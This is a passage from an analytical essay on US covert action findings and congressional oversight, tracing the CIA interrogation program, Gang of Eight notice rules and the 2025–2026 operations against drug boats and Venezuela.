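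Finally, a finding may not authorize anyone to break the law. Cohen had pressed for this because Sporkin had told the Iran-Contra investigators that a President could avoid a public law by making a program covert. The committee's report describes the condition as a ban on violating the Constitution, while the text in the U.S. Code adds "any statute of the United States". But the committee explained that restrictions on open arms transfers by the Pentagon would not apply to covert CIA transfers, even of weapons that came from the Pentagon. The missiles reached Iran this way in 1986, so this condition might well have allowed the sales.

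The Act also extended the ban on spending without a finding to money from any source that an agency controlled, including funds held by third parties. This would have covered the Iranian profits that North used for the contras, if the government controlled them. The President also had to give the chairman of each intelligence committee a signed copy of the finding when he gave notice. Once he had done so, an aide could no longer destroy the only signed copy, as Poindexter had.

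### What a President can still leave out

The Act does not require a finding to contain any evidence. A President could still rely on a claim that American intelligence does not support, like the one about the Iran-Iraq war in North's memorandum, without mentioning the claim or its source in the finding. The Senate committee planned to obtain an analysis of the foreign policy objectives behind each finding, but that would depend on its own procedures and on what officials gave it.

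The President also does not have to record the alternatives he rejected, even though Cohen described covert action as a last resort for goals that diplomacy could not achieve, and the word "necessary" suggests something similar. Senator Alan Cranston had proposed that the justification for a covert arms transfer include an analysis of whether it contradicted stated US policy, but the Act does not require one. For the Iran sales, somebody would have had to write down that the government was publicly refusing to deal with terrorists.

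A finding also does not need to include a measure of success. The condition about the hostages that might have ended the Iran sales was in North's memorandum, not in the finding. If a finding has no such test, officials can keep an operation going by deciding later what it was supposed to achieve.

Findings under the Act have no expiry date. Directive 286 cancelled a finding after its annual review unless the President renewed it in writing or directed otherwise, but he could withdraw that rule at any time. The Act requires him to report significant changes to an operation, but that requirement does not cover an operation that continues unchanged after its original purpose has gone.

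The Act also kept the phrase that had started the dispute, "in a timely fashion". The Senate committee said it read the phrase to mean Bush's "few days" and had not accepted Cooper's opinion. It acknowledged, however, that if the Constitution allows a President to wait longer, Congress cannot take that power away, and that only the courts could decide whether it does. A member of Congress could not bring such a case without knowing about the operation.

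## 2001 to 2009: a broad authorization and the CIA interrogation program

Congress wrote the 1991 Act after an operation whose findings were late, hidden or missing. The CIA's detention program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, is a different test of the Act. The President signed a written authorization six months before the agency took its first prisoner, but the authorization did not mention interrogation.

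### What President Bush signed

On September 17, 2001, President George W. Bush signed a Memorandum of Notification that let the CIA capture and detain people who posed "a continuing, serious threat of violence or death" to Americans or who were planning terrorism. Before then, the CIA could detain only specific, named people, and only until prosecutors brought charges. The memorandum let CIA officers decide whom to detain, on what evidence and for how long. The most detailed public account of it is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014).

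The committee found that the Memorandum did not mention interrogations or how to conduct them. However, in a 2006 passage that emptywheel quotes, the New York Times cited three former intelligence officials who understood the document to authorize the CIA to "capture, detain and interrogate" suspects. The committee's account is better evidence of the wording because it cites the text itself, but the officials may have accurately described how the CIA came to read it.

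The CIA linked the interrogations to the Memorandum in its own papers. On January 28, 2003, its director, George Tenet, issued rules titled as guidelines for interrogations "conducted pursuant to" the Memorandum (CIA, 2003). The CIA worded the opening sentence more carefully, applying the rules to people "detained pursuant to" the Memorandum. In 2015 the agency declassified the fact that the Memorandum had authorized the whole program, according to a records request by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2015).

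Officials seem to have read the authorization more narrowly at first. In early November 2001, CIA headquarters decided that interrogators could use methods that "generally comport with commonly accepted practices deemed lawful by U.S. courts". This suggests that not everyone took Bush's signature as permission for coercion. The CIA seems to have chosen its methods later and then cited the broadest document it had as authority for them, much as officials had once placed assassination planning under NSC 5412/2.

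The 1993 directive called for a new memorandum for each new method. One could reasonably treat questioning as an ordinary part of holding a prisoner that needs no separate mention. This is much less reasonable for waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a prisoner so that he feels he is drowning.

The specific parts of the Memorandum turned out to be useful. In October 2001 Tenet told officers to put every request and approval for a capture or detention in writing. In December James Pavitt, who ran CIA operations, withdrew that rule and gave some officers "blanket approval" to decide who met the President's standard. By March 2002, headquarters was telling officers they could detain people who might merely know something about important targets. The Memorandum did not allow this, and in April 2003 a CIA lawyer cabled the agency's stations to say so.

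The lawyer could correct his own agency by quoting the detention standard that Bush had signed. The committee later found that the CIA had wrongly detained at least 26 people. The Memorandum set no standard for interrogation, so nobody could use it to count wrongful interrogations in the same way.

### Legal reasons built on the CIA's facts

The government did write down its reasons for the interrogation methods, in Justice Department memoranda. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Declassified Narrative* (2009) uses CIA records to set out the order of events. In late March 2002, the United States captured Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA took for a senior al-Qaeda figure. In mid-May, CIA lawyers proposed waterboarding and other methods to senior officials. On July 17, the national security advisor told Tenet that he could go ahead if the Office of Legal Counsel, which had defended Reagan's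 silence on Iran, found the methods lawful.

The office orally approved some of the techniques on July 24 and waterboarding on July 26, and issued the written opinion on August 1. Anyone who noticed a flaw while finishing the text would have had to withdraw permission the CIA already had, though the lawyers may well have worked out their reasons before giving the oral approvals.

CIA lawyers had already considered, in late 2001 and early 2002, whether "a novel application of the necessity defense" could protect officials who tortured prisoners to save lives. A second opinion of August 1, 2002, addressed to the White House counsel, included that defense.

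The opinion on Abu Zubaydah covered ten techniques, including waterboarding, sleep deprivation and confinement in a cramped box. American law forbids acts "specifically intended" to cause severe physical or mental pain or suffering. The Office of Legal Counsel interpreted severe mental pain or suffering to require mental harm that lasts, for example, months or years. It concluded that waterboarding would not cause such harm, because the military had used a form of it in a course that prepares American service members for capture. It also concluded that an interrogator who did not expect to cause severe pain or suffering would lack the intent the crime requires.

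The comparison with the training course, which reached the lawyers through the CIA, is the weak point. A trainee, unlike a detainee, knows that his instructors are on his side and that the course will end. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general reported that the training experience was "so different from subsequent Agency usage as to make it almost irrelevant".

The opinion also repeated what the CIA had told the lawyers about Abu Zubaydah. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared those statements with the agency's records.

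| Statement in the August 2002 opinion | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| He was the "third or fourth man" in al-Qaeda | One source had said this and then recanted; a CIA lawyer received an email about it on July 10 |
| He helped plan the September 11 attacks | CIA records do not support this |
| He was believed to have written al-Qaeda's manual on resisting interrogation | CIA records do not support this |
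| His interrogators were "certain" that he was withholding information about planned attacks | They had written that their aim was to become confident that he was not |

The Office of Legal Counsel did not check these facts. It wrote that its advice rested on facts "which you have provided to us" and would not necessarily apply if they changed. This condition protected the lawyers more than it limited the CIA, because only the CIA could tell whether the facts had changed. The committee found that the agency rarely reported its errors.

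The opinion applied only to Abu Zubaydah, but the CIA used the techniques on other prisoners. The Attorney General did not say until July 2003 that the same principles could cover those prisoners. A month later a CIA lawyer told the inspector general that every other detainee was "outside the opinion because the opinion was written for Zubaydah".

Even so, the opinion was a much better record than a finding that only calls an operation important. It contained claims that somebody with access to the CIA's files could check. In May 2004 the inspector general reported that interrogators had used waterboarding differently from how the opinion described it. Jack Goldsmith, who then headed the Office of Legal Counsel, told the CIA that his office had never decided whether the techniques met constitutional standards. Tenet suspended the techniques on May 24. Three days later Goldsmith wrote that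 the CIA's practice might not have matched the opinion's "assumptions and limitations".

Here written reasoning helped to stop something, but only after 21 months and with the work of an inspector who was not running the program. The effect was short-lived. On July 22 the Attorney General again approved nine of the ten techniques, for use on one prisoner, in a one-paragraph letter without legal analysis.

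By 2005 the reasoning had become partly circular. The CIA's medical staff complained in April that they had joined the program on the understanding that lawyers had already found the techniques "legal, permitted and safe". A draft legal opinion now relied on the staff's own judgment that the techniques were safe. In May the CIA nevertheless told the Justice Department that, in its medical staff's view, the program had "effectively avoided severe physical pain and suffering". The department's Office of Legal Counsel issued three new opinions that month.

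One of the later memos also found the techniques lawful partly on the ground that they had produced intelligence that saved lives. The government could not have given this reason in August 2002, when there were no results yet. By the time of the later memo, it was defending a continuing program partly by citing the results of earlier interrogations.

### What the CIA and the Republican minority disputed

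The CIA answered the study in June 2013. It accepted that it had been unprepared to run prisons and had managed the early sites badly, but it denied having set out to mislead anyone. It said it had found no evidence that its officers knowingly gave false information to the Justice Department. The email of July 10, 2002, makes this harder to believe about the "third or fourth man" claim, but the lawyer may not have read the email or may not have thought that one retraction disproved the claim.

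The committee's Republican minority objected that the study's staff had interviewed nobody. The Justice Department was investigating CIA personnel and the agency would not compel them to talk, so the staff used more than six million pages of documents and interviews that the inspector general and the CIA's historians had already conducted. I think the objection is reasonable to some extent about intent, since an officer's cables may not show what he believed, but much weaker about whether the statements to the Justice Department matched the CIA's records.

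The study also lacks about 9,400 CIA documents, which the White House withheld while it considered whether to claim executive privilege. The White House never gave the committee an answer. That makes me more cautious about the study's findings on what senior officials knew. According to CIA records, no CIA officer briefed Bush on the specific techniques before April 2006, though somebody outside the CIA could have told him earlier. By April 2006, interrogators had used the techniques on 38 of the 39 prisoners known to have undergone them.

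The CIA and the minority also argued that prisoners had given valuable intelligence after interrogators used the techniques on them. The agency added that nobody could know whether other methods would have obtained it. The committee examined 20 of the successes the CIA cited most prominently and found each account wrong in important respects. In some cases the prisoner had given the information before the techniques began, and in others the government already had it from other sources.

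The CIA and the committee disagreed even about the number of prisoners. The CIA had said that it held fewer than 100, and the committee counted at least 119. The agency replied that the difference was not "substantively meaningful". Michael Hayden, who ran the CIA from 2006, reportedly did not consider it significant either. But in January 2009, after an internal review had found at least 112 detainees, an officer wrote in an email to himself that Hayden had told him to "keep the detainee number at 98" and to pick whatever date made that possible. The email, like Weinberger's notes in the Iran affair, is a private record that reveals more than the official account given to Congress.

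### What congressional leaders heard

The Senate committee knew about the new power to detain people before the CIA held anyone under it. In February 2002, the committee's staff worried that nobody had reviewed the power's legality. A CIA lawyer said that talking to them was "the only peer review" his office had had, and that it had helped the lawyers understand what the Memorandum allowed. This is limited but direct evidence that committee staff can improve an agency's legal thinking.

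The CIA was much less open about what followed. On April 18 it told the committee that it had "no current plans to develop a detention facility", although it was already holding Abu Zubaydah in one. It first described the interrogation techniques to congressional leaders in September, after using them on him.

On September 4, 2002, CIA officials briefed the leaders of the House intelligence committee, Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi. Two days later, a CIA lawyer edited the draft record of the meeting, deleting a sentence reporting that those present had "questioned the legality of these techniques if other countries would use them". Jose Rodriguez, who headed the CIA's Counterterrorism Center, replied that the edited version was "short and sweet".

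The CIA briefed the Senate committee's leaders, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, on September 27. The CIA's record of the briefing is one paragraph stating that it took place, and the committee has no record of its own. When Graham asked for more information, CIA officers discussed how to "get off the hook on the cheap". They delayed the next update until he had left the committee.

These records became important in May 2009, when the CIA released a list of its briefings. According to the list, officers had told Goss and Pelosi about the techniques already used on Abu Zubaydah. Pelosi, by then Speaker of the House, said they had told her the agency was not using waterboarding, though it had waterboarded him the month before the briefing. Goss remembered that the leaders had understood what the CIA was doing. Leon Panetta, the agency's new director, cautioned that the list came from officers'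 notes and recollections, and left it to Congress to judge its accuracy.

The deleted sentence, which the public learned of only in 2014, gives each side a little support. It suggests that the leaders heard enough about the techniques to ask whether they were legal, but it doesn't indicate whether officers said they had already waterboarded somebody, which is what Pelosi disputed. The deletion also shows that the CIA removed a member's doubts from the account it kept.

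Graham was better placed, because he recorded his daily activities in notebooks. The CIA said it had briefed him on four dates, but his notebooks showed a briefing on only one of them. The agency conceded that he was right, so his notebooks were more accurate than its files, at least about the dates.

The Bush administration also used the CIA's accounts of such conversations as legal support. In July 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that, according to the CIA, no member of Congress briefed on the program had said that it should stop or that the techniques were inappropriate. The office treated this as evidence that the program did not "shock the conscience", which is a constitutional test. But the CIA's own records show that Senator John McCain had told its officers in September 2006 that sleep deprivation and waterboarding were torture, and he could not correct the opinion because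 he had not seen it.

### Senator Rockefeller's sealed letter

In July 2003 John D. Rockefeller IV, who had become the Senate committee's senior Democrat that year, attended a briefing on a different secret program, in which the National Security Agency intercepted communications without court warrants. On July 17 he put his doubts on record in a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that without staff or counsel to consult he could not evaluate the program, much less endorse it. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms.

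He released the letter in December 2005, after the New York Times had revealed the program. In a statement that month, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, he complained that the information given to Congress had been "so overly restricted" that members could not conduct meaningful oversight. The letter shows that he held much the same view more than two years earlier, before he could know how the public would react to the program.

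The letter recorded his reaction, though, and little of what the briefers had told him. No one else on the committee could read it while it was sealed, and the surveillance continued.

His notes on the interrogation program recorded more of what officials had told him. He and a staff director took handwritten notes during a CIA briefing on March 7, 2005, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence has no other record of that meeting. The committee later used the notes to show that the briefers had been wrong on several points, including their claim that the CIA carefully screened everyone who might have contact with prisoners.

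### Was it covert action at all?

In 2009 senior officials disagreed about whether the rules on covert action had applied to the interrogation program. Dennis Blair, the nominee for director of national intelligence, told senators that both the interrogation program and the surveillance program "involved sensitive collection activities rather than covert actions". Panetta agreed about the surveillance program but did not say whether the interrogations were covert action. Hayden said that the detention and interrogation program "began life as a covert action". The CIA's 2015 guidance, as the ACLU quotes it, supports Hayden's description.

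Both views are understandable. Questioning a prisoner is a way of gathering information, and espionage needs no finding. But seizing people abroad and holding them in secret prisons, with the help of foreign governments, looks more like covert action.

The classification mattered because the law let the President limit notice to the Gang of Eight only for covert action. If Blair was right, the full committees should have known about the interrogations from the start, whereas Hayden's view would have let the President tell only the eight leaders, provided he gave a reason.

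The administration began by telling only the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee about the interrogation program. The Congressional Research Service notes that neither the statute nor the committees' rules seemed to provide for briefing only this "Gang of Four". It also reported in 2010 that nobody had established whether past Presidents had given the required reasons for limiting notice. Later that year, Congress required Presidents to give those reasons in writing.

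### The case for and against small briefings

Representative Jane Harman, the House committee's senior Democrat, complained in a January 2006 letter to Bush that members could not take notes or consult lawyers and colleagues. Rockefeller's and Graham's notes show that the ban on writing things down was not absolute. But a lawyer might have asked why the August 2002 opinion mentioned only one prisoner, and a member without a lawyer, or without the opinion, was unlikely to think of that question. The Senate committee did not receive the opinion until 2004.

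Critics also contend that officials sometimes gave members of Congress no chance to approve or disapprove. The law does not require their approval, so this complaint is about whether officials sought their opinion.

Peter Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee in 2009, supported small briefings and thought that members who claimed to be powerless were making excuses. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" he told a newspaper, adding that he had once got a policy changed by complaining to Bush. Rockefeller himself wanted to keep the procedure, and in 2009 he and Senator Olympia Snowe wrote that it could serve "quick and timely notifications on extraordinarily sensitive covert actions".

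I find this convincing for a rescue or an escape, where secrecy is needed for days or weeks. The members of Congress who settled the final text of the Act in 1991 had such cases in mind when they wrote of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life". They also expected the executive branch to limit just as strictly which of its own people were told.

The interrogation program had been running for years when the CIA first briefed the full Senate intelligence committee on September 6, 2006, a few hours before Bush publicly acknowledged the program. By then, 117 of the 119 known detainees had entered CIA custody. The CIA's press office had meanwhile been giving selected journalists classified information about the program, so it is difficult to argue that briefing the committee's senators would have been riskier.

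Congress's control of money did not help much either, because the few members who knew about the program could not easily ask colleagues who had never heard of it to vote against it. Once both committees knew, Congress passed a bill in February 2008 limiting the CIA to the interrogation methods in the Army's field manual, but Bush vetoed it in March. The program was public by then, so the wider briefings were probably not the only reason Congress acted.

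### The interrogation tapes

The CIA had videotaped interrogations of Abu Zubaydah and another prisoner, Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. The tapes could have shown how closely the interrogators had followed the Justice Department's opinion. By early 2003 the agency was considering destroying them. In a CIA memorandum about a briefing that February, an officer wrote that Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's new chairman, "gave his assent" to destroying the tapes. Roberts later disputed this, and the committee has no record of its own to settle the matter.

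In the fall of 2005, Senator Carl Levin proposed an independent commission on the treatment of detainees. John Rizzo, a senior CIA lawyer, wrote on October 31 that such a commission would "surface the tapes' existence", and suggested seeking support in Washington for destroying them. Another CIA lawyer replied that commissions tend to make very broad demands for documents, and that the agency should have destroyed the tapes years earlier "in the normal course of business". The Senate rejected Levin's proposal on November 8, and the CIA destroyed the tapes the next day.

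Officials destroyed the evidence when an inquiry seemed possible, as with the finding that Poindexter tore up, but this time the destruction helped lead to an inquiry. After the committee learned of it in December 2007, its staff began reading the cables that described the interrogations. What they found led the committee to vote 14 to 1 in March 2009 for the full study.

Hayden had assured the committee that the cables were "a more than adequate representation of the tapes". They were detailed enough to contradict much of what the CIA had told the Justice Department and Congress. But CIA personnel had written the cables, and without the tapes the committee could not check what they had left out.

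## 2010 to 2026: written reasons for limiting notice, and covert programs disclosed while under way

In October 2010, Congress changed the rules for covert actions that a President discloses only to eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight. The President can still limit notice in this way, but must provide more written documentation when he does. The House intelligence committee's bill would have gone further by removing the Gang of Eight from the statute and letting each intelligence committee set its own procedures for restricted briefings, which would have taken the choice away from the President. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Obama administration announced in July 2009 that the President's senior advisers would recommend a veto, and the House eventually accepted the Senate's milder version.

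### What the President must now write down

Since 2010, a President who limits notice has had to give the leaders a written statement of his reasons. The law already required a statement before then, but it did not have to be in writing.

Within 180 days of the statement, the president must either give every member of both intelligence committees access to the finding or submit a new statement explaining why the limit is still essential. The Congressional Research Service describes this second statement as going to all committee members, but under the U.S. Code, it goes only to the leaders, who already know about the operation. Each new statement starts another 180 days, and the law doesn't limit the number of renewals.

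The President must tell the other committee members that a finding exists and that only the leaders have it. He must also give them a general description, though it can be as vague as his reasons for secrecy require. This partly answers Senator Cohen, who had asked how senators could judge the secrecy of an operation they had never heard of.

The President must keep every statement of reasons and a record of which members received the finding and when. Such a record could have settled Senator Graham's dispute with the CIA about when it had briefed him. It would have helped Pelosi less, because the law requires it to include only names and dates, and she disagreed with the agency about what its officers had told her.

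Either committee can now ask for the legal basis of a covert action. The need was clear, because the Senate committee had waited until 2004 for the Justice Department's 2002 opinion on interrogation. But the agencies' duty to provide such material is subject to "due regard" for protecting sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters", and an agency could cite those words to refuse.

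Significant changes to an operation and significant new undertakings under an old finding now also require written notice. In deciding whether an undertaking is significant, the President must consider, among other things, whether it could kill someone, expand existing authorities, cost a lot of money or seriously damage diplomatic relations if it became public. The mining of Nicaragua's harbors would have met several of these tests.

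In 2014 Congress began requiring the President to have a written plan for responding to an unauthorized disclosure of each type of activity in a covert action. Congress does not automatically receive the plan. The provision does not require the planned response to be true, so the plan may contain a candid explanation or a cover story. Officials write it before they know how a disclosure will happen. An investigator who obtained the plan could compare it with the finding and with what officials eventually told the public.

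### One finding from signature to renewal

Suppose a President signs a finding on February 1, 2027, to stop missile parts from passing through a port in Kelmar, an invented country. The CIA will pay two dock managers to delay or lose containers. On February 2 the President sends the finding to only the eight leaders and explains in writing that notice is limited because Kelmar's police would kill the dock managers if the plan leaked. The chairs of the two intelligence committees get signed copies. The White House records the eight names and the date, and tells the remaining committee members that a finding exists, describing it as a program against the spread of missiles. The payments start on February 10.

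In April the CIA proposes to wreck a crane at night. Because this could kill a watchman, the President notifies the leaders in writing on April 20, before the sabotage, and again gives reasons for telling nobody else. This notice has its own 180-day limit, which ends on October 17.

In June both dock managers leave Kelmar with their families. The limit on the original finding runs out on August 1, and the reason the President gave in February no longer applies. He can open the finding to both committees or write down another reason. Say he writes that disclosure would embarrass an ally that lent the CIA a boat. That may be a good reason, but the leaders now have two documents and can ask why the first did not mention the ally. If the President submits the new statement on August 1, he will have to make the same choice again by January 28, 2028.

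This directly checks later rationalization, because the President has to justify the same decision more than once, in writing, to people who have kept his earlier answer. But this requirement covers only the decision to limit notice. The statute does not require him to explain every six months why the missile program is still necessary, or to say whether it has stopped any missiles.

A committee member outside the group of eight would know from February that some program against missiles existed. She could press her committee to ask for the program's legal basis, but she would have no way to know that someone might die at the port.

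If the President had told nobody beforehand, the older rule on "timely" notice would apply, and the 2010 amendments did not define "timely." None of these duties applies unless the operation counts as a covert action.

### The draft finding that became a military campaign

The campaign against drug traffickers that President Trump began in 2025 shows how much depends on that classification. The fullest account of its origins is a November 2025 Washington Post investigation, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *White House blew past legal concerns in deadly strikes on drug boats*. It relies on interviews with almost 20 people, most of them anonymous.

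By this account, White House officials first wanted the CIA to carry out lethal strikes on traffickers, and work began on a finding. Skeptical lawyers at the CIA and elsewhere asked whether the government could lawfully kill civilians who smuggled drugs but were not trying to attack Americans, and whether it could kill people without knowing their names. A covert action is also supposed to conceal who carried it out, but Stephen Miller, Trump's homeland security adviser, and his team wanted to publish videos of the strikes.

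In late spring, although the lawyers still objected, the administration went ahead with a plan to use the military instead. The first strike on a boat, in early September, killed 11 people. By August 2026 the military had destroyed 67 vessels and killed more than 220 people, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Given Up Fishing*.

None of these strikes needed a finding. An activity is a covert action only if the government intends to hide its role, and Trump publicized the strikes himself. The exemption for "traditional" military activities matters more when the military does something it does not announce, at least at first. Either way, the President does not have to state an objective in writing or tell the intelligence committees beforehand. Congress has separate rules for the use of armed force, including the War Powers Resolution. Trump notified Congress of the first boat strike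 two days afterwards.

The draft finding gave skeptical lawyers something to object to, and the administration turned to the military just after they objected. This is some evidence that requiring a written authorization can delay an operation. But the military plan was already under discussion, so the lawyers may only have hastened the switch, and the killings went ahead on a different legal basis.

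The military campaign had its own written justification, a classified opinion of several dozen pages from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It reportedly argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with "narcoterrorists". A senior official told the Post that the opinion "memorialized a decision" by eight lawyers, four career and four politically appointed, who had unanimously found that the President could legally order the operations. The word "memorialized" suggests that the lawyers reached their conclusion before anyone wrote it up. The Post dates the opinion only to the summer, so it is unclear whether it was written before the first strike. Critics dispute the argument's factual basis. One person familiar with the debate told the Post that there are no "organized armed groups seeking to kill Americans".

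Outsiders cannot check the opinion's claims against the evidence the way the Senate committee later checked the 2002 opinion on Abu Zubaydah. Even legislators have had difficulty doing so. KRDO reported that in late October 2025 Pentagon officials went to brief a group of legislators who expected to discuss whether the strikes were legal, but the military lawyers due to attend did not come. CNN pointed out that military lawyers with doubts could not overrule the opinion because it is the prevailing legal interpretation within the executive branch.

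### New lawyers and a signed finding

The proposal for a CIA finding came back in the fall of 2025. At the end of September, the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, made his deputy, Michael Ellis, acting general counsel as well. Ellis replaced a career lawyer who had questioned the legality of lethal force. Two people told the Post that Ellis supported the finding. Trump signed it in October.

The administration disputes that it removed people to get the answer it wanted. A CIA spokeswoman said that Ratcliffe chose Ellis for his reputation as one of the country's finest national security lawyers. The National Security Council had lost its entire full-time legal staff by the summer, but a senior official said that more lawyers were now handling its business from the White House counsel's office. One former official dismissed the worries inside the CIA as "a lot of hand-wringing" by people who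 disliked the mission or were nervous about it.

Even if all of that is right, the episode weakens Daugherty's claim that layers of review make rogue operations impossible. The law requires a finding but not a lawyer's approval. The review rests on presidential directives and custom, and the President and his appointees choose the reviewers. A proposal that had met resistance in the spring won the support of the CIA's top lawyer in the fall, after a new person had taken the job. The Post's account does not establish whether the text had also improved.

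### What Trump confirmed about Venezuela

On October 15, 2025, the New York Times revealed that the CIA had new authority to operate in Venezuela (Barnes and Pager, 2025, *Trump Administration Authorizes Covert C.I.A. Action in Venezuela*). Reporters asked Trump the same day why he had given it. "I authorized for two reasons, really," he replied (Michigan Public, 2025, *Trump confirms the CIA is conducting covert operations inside Venezuela*). He said that Venezuela had emptied its prisons into the United States and that drugs were coming in from there, many by sea. He would not say whether the CIA could act against Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president.

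Anonymous officials were more open about Maduro. The Nightly's *Donald Trump boat attacks* describes an authority that would allow lethal operations in Venezuela and covert action against Maduro or his government. An administration official described it in much the same way in To Vima. The Post's sources called the finding broad and aggressive and said it targeted transnational criminal organizations. It is hard to tell from these accounts whether the finding named Maduro as a target or whether officials thought its terms were broad enough to include him.

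In his answer, Trump gave his own reasons for a covert action on the record before anyone knew how it would turn out, which is unusual for a President. The public could not read the finding, so it had no way to check whether the finding gave the same two reasons. Members of the intelligence committees who had read it could check, but they were not free to publish the result.

Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, said publicly that Americans deserved to know whether the administration was "pursuing a regime-change operation". In 1980, her committee had lost its statutory right to reports on covert action.

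The 2014 amendment should also have applied here. If the Times got its story from an unauthorized disclosure, the White House should have had a written plan for responding. Trump may have followed that plan or ignored it, but only someone with access to it could tell.

In November 2025 the Times reported that Trump had approved CIA measures inside Venezuela that might "prepare a battlefield for further action", according to Raw Story's *Trump signs off on covert CIA ops*. On December 24 a drone hit a Venezuelan dock. Trump mentioned the attack in a radio interview two days later, and anonymous sources then attributed it to the CIA in AP's *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (2025) and in a separate report by The Intercept (2025).

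A President who talks publicly about a covert action does not cancel the finding behind it. The definition of covert action depends on intent, so an operation that began in secret should still count as covert after he mentions it. An operation that he planned from the start to announce would arguably not be covert, which could give a President an argument for skipping the finding.

### The capture of Maduro

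On January 3, 2026, US forces seized Maduro without advance notice to Congress. Trump explained that "Congress has a tendency to leak," Newsday reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the mission had depended on conditions that had to be right "night after night," so officials could not call legislators and say it might happen at some point in the next 15 days. He said officials called members of Congress immediately afterwards, according to Scripps News.

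The administration described the raid as law enforcement. Maduro had been under indictment in the United States since 2020, and the House Republican Policy Committee cited in a memo an inherent presidential power to have fugitives arrested abroad. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate intelligence committee, agreed that Congress does not need to be told about every arrest, according to The Pulse of NH's *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified*.

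The covert action statute exempts "traditional" law enforcement by law enforcement agencies and routine support for it, but a military raid on a foreign capital would be a strange example of routine support. The administration probably did not need the exemption, because it announced the raid at once. The law enforcement label mattered more in the argument about whether Trump had started a war without Congress.

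The covert action rules weaken Rubio's argument about timing. Under them, a President reports a finding once he has approved it, even if he does not yet know which night the operation will take place. Senator Chris Coons pointed out that the forces had been rehearsing for months. Rubio answered that they rehearsed partly to find out whether the raid was feasible enough to offer the President as an option, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*. That would justify some of the delay, but not withholding notice after Trump had chosen the option.

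The danger of leaks is a better reason, since a warning to Maduro could have gotten Americans killed. But Congress created the Gang of Eight for that situation. PolitiFact notes that administrations usually tell at least those eight leaders, and that before the strike on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 this administration told Republicans but not Democrats. Limiting the number of people who knew did not require choosing them by party. The administration was also a source of disclosures about Venezuela, since one of its officials had described the October finding to reporters and Trump had talked about the dock strike on the radio.

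Democrats also objected to Rubio's earlier assurance that there was no intention to invade Venezuela. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Rubio "absolutely lied to Congress". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported both this accusation and Rubio's reply that legislators had asked about an invasion, whereas this was a law enforcement operation.

One former official told the Post that the administration was already considering a "snatch and grab" of Maduro by midsummer 2025. Even if that is true, it does not establish what Rubio intended when he spoke to legislators. A finding would have had to state an objective before the raid began, and legislators could have compared that objective with what Rubio had told them. Because the administration treated the raid as a military and police matter, no law required it to write one.

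### The fishing boats near the Galápagos

In the next case, unlike the military boat strikes, nobody claimed responsibility and the CIA may well have had a finding. On January 20, 2026, the Ecuadorian fishing vessel Fiorella disappeared with eight men aboard. Two crew members who were out in a skiff saw smoke in its direction. On March 17 a drone hit another boat, the Negra Francisca Duarte II, and nine days later a third, the Don Maca, came under attack. Three survivors of the March 17 attack told Reuters that armed, English-speaking men in military-style uniforms took them aboard a vessel, hooded them and tied their hands. The men then handed them over to a Salvadoran navy ship, and the survivors eventually flew home.

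Will Freeman, who studies organized crime in Latin America, published one of the first investigations in June. In July Amnesty International used tracking data to reconstruct the Fiorella's route. On August 13 the Washington Post reported, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that the attacks were part of a "covert action" program. Talking Points Memo quotes the passage and adds that the Post could not determine whether contractors or other governments had taken part.

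Official statements have revealed much less. The Pentagon denied any involvement and, according to Common Dreams, said that US Southern Command, which runs American military operations in the region, had not known of the attacks. When Reuters later asked about the attacks, Southern Command declined to comment, citing "operational security and force protection reasons". El Salvador's navy said in March that it had rescued 16 shipwrecked Ecuadorians.

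The Pentagon's denial and the Post's report could both be true, because the CIA can act without Southern Command. Amnesty International repeats the allegation that the President directly approved the attack on the Fiorella, which goes beyond what the Post quotes its source as saying. A covert action program needs the President's approval, but he may have approved a broad program without hearing about any particular boat.

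The October finding may have authorized the attacks, since sources described it as covering criminal organizations and lethal force. If so, the CIA would not have needed a new finding. But the President should have given written notice of a significant undertaking, because attacks on crewed boats risk killing people. No such notice is public, nor is any finding for the program.

Even if investigators obtain the finding, they may not learn from it who was in the boats. The surveillance plane linked to the attacks was reportedly registered to a private company in Virginia. The finding need not mention such a company, because the statute does not count the government's own contractors as third parties. The finding could also refer to a foreign partner without naming El Salvador. But it would have to list the US agencies with a significant role, which would help test the Pentagon's denial.

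Former officials were puzzled that the government would attack some boats in secret while boasting about attacking others. According to the Post's report, as relayed in Common Dreams' *Mysterious Attacks on Ecuadoran Fishing Boats Carried Out by Covert CIA Operation*, the public has seen no evidence that these crews were trafficking drugs, although fishermen in the area are known to deliver fuel to smugglers. The finding might explain the secrecy, but it can't help the missing men's families while it stays classified.

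### What the committees can compare a finding with

Members who do receive a finding still need other information to judge it. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), published by Reuters in November 2026, reports that they sometimes did not get it. Two people familiar with the matter said that legislators and their staffs briefly received no intelligence reports from the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, in the days after the June 2025 strikes on Iran and again after Maduro's capture. Her team had accused legislators of leaking.

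The report does not say that anyone withheld a finding. But the interruptions came just after two major operations, when members had the most reason to compare the administration's claims with the intelligence. The memorandum behind the 1986 Iran finding relied on a view of the Iran-Iraq war that American intelligence did not support. A committee can catch an error like that only if it also sees the intelligence.

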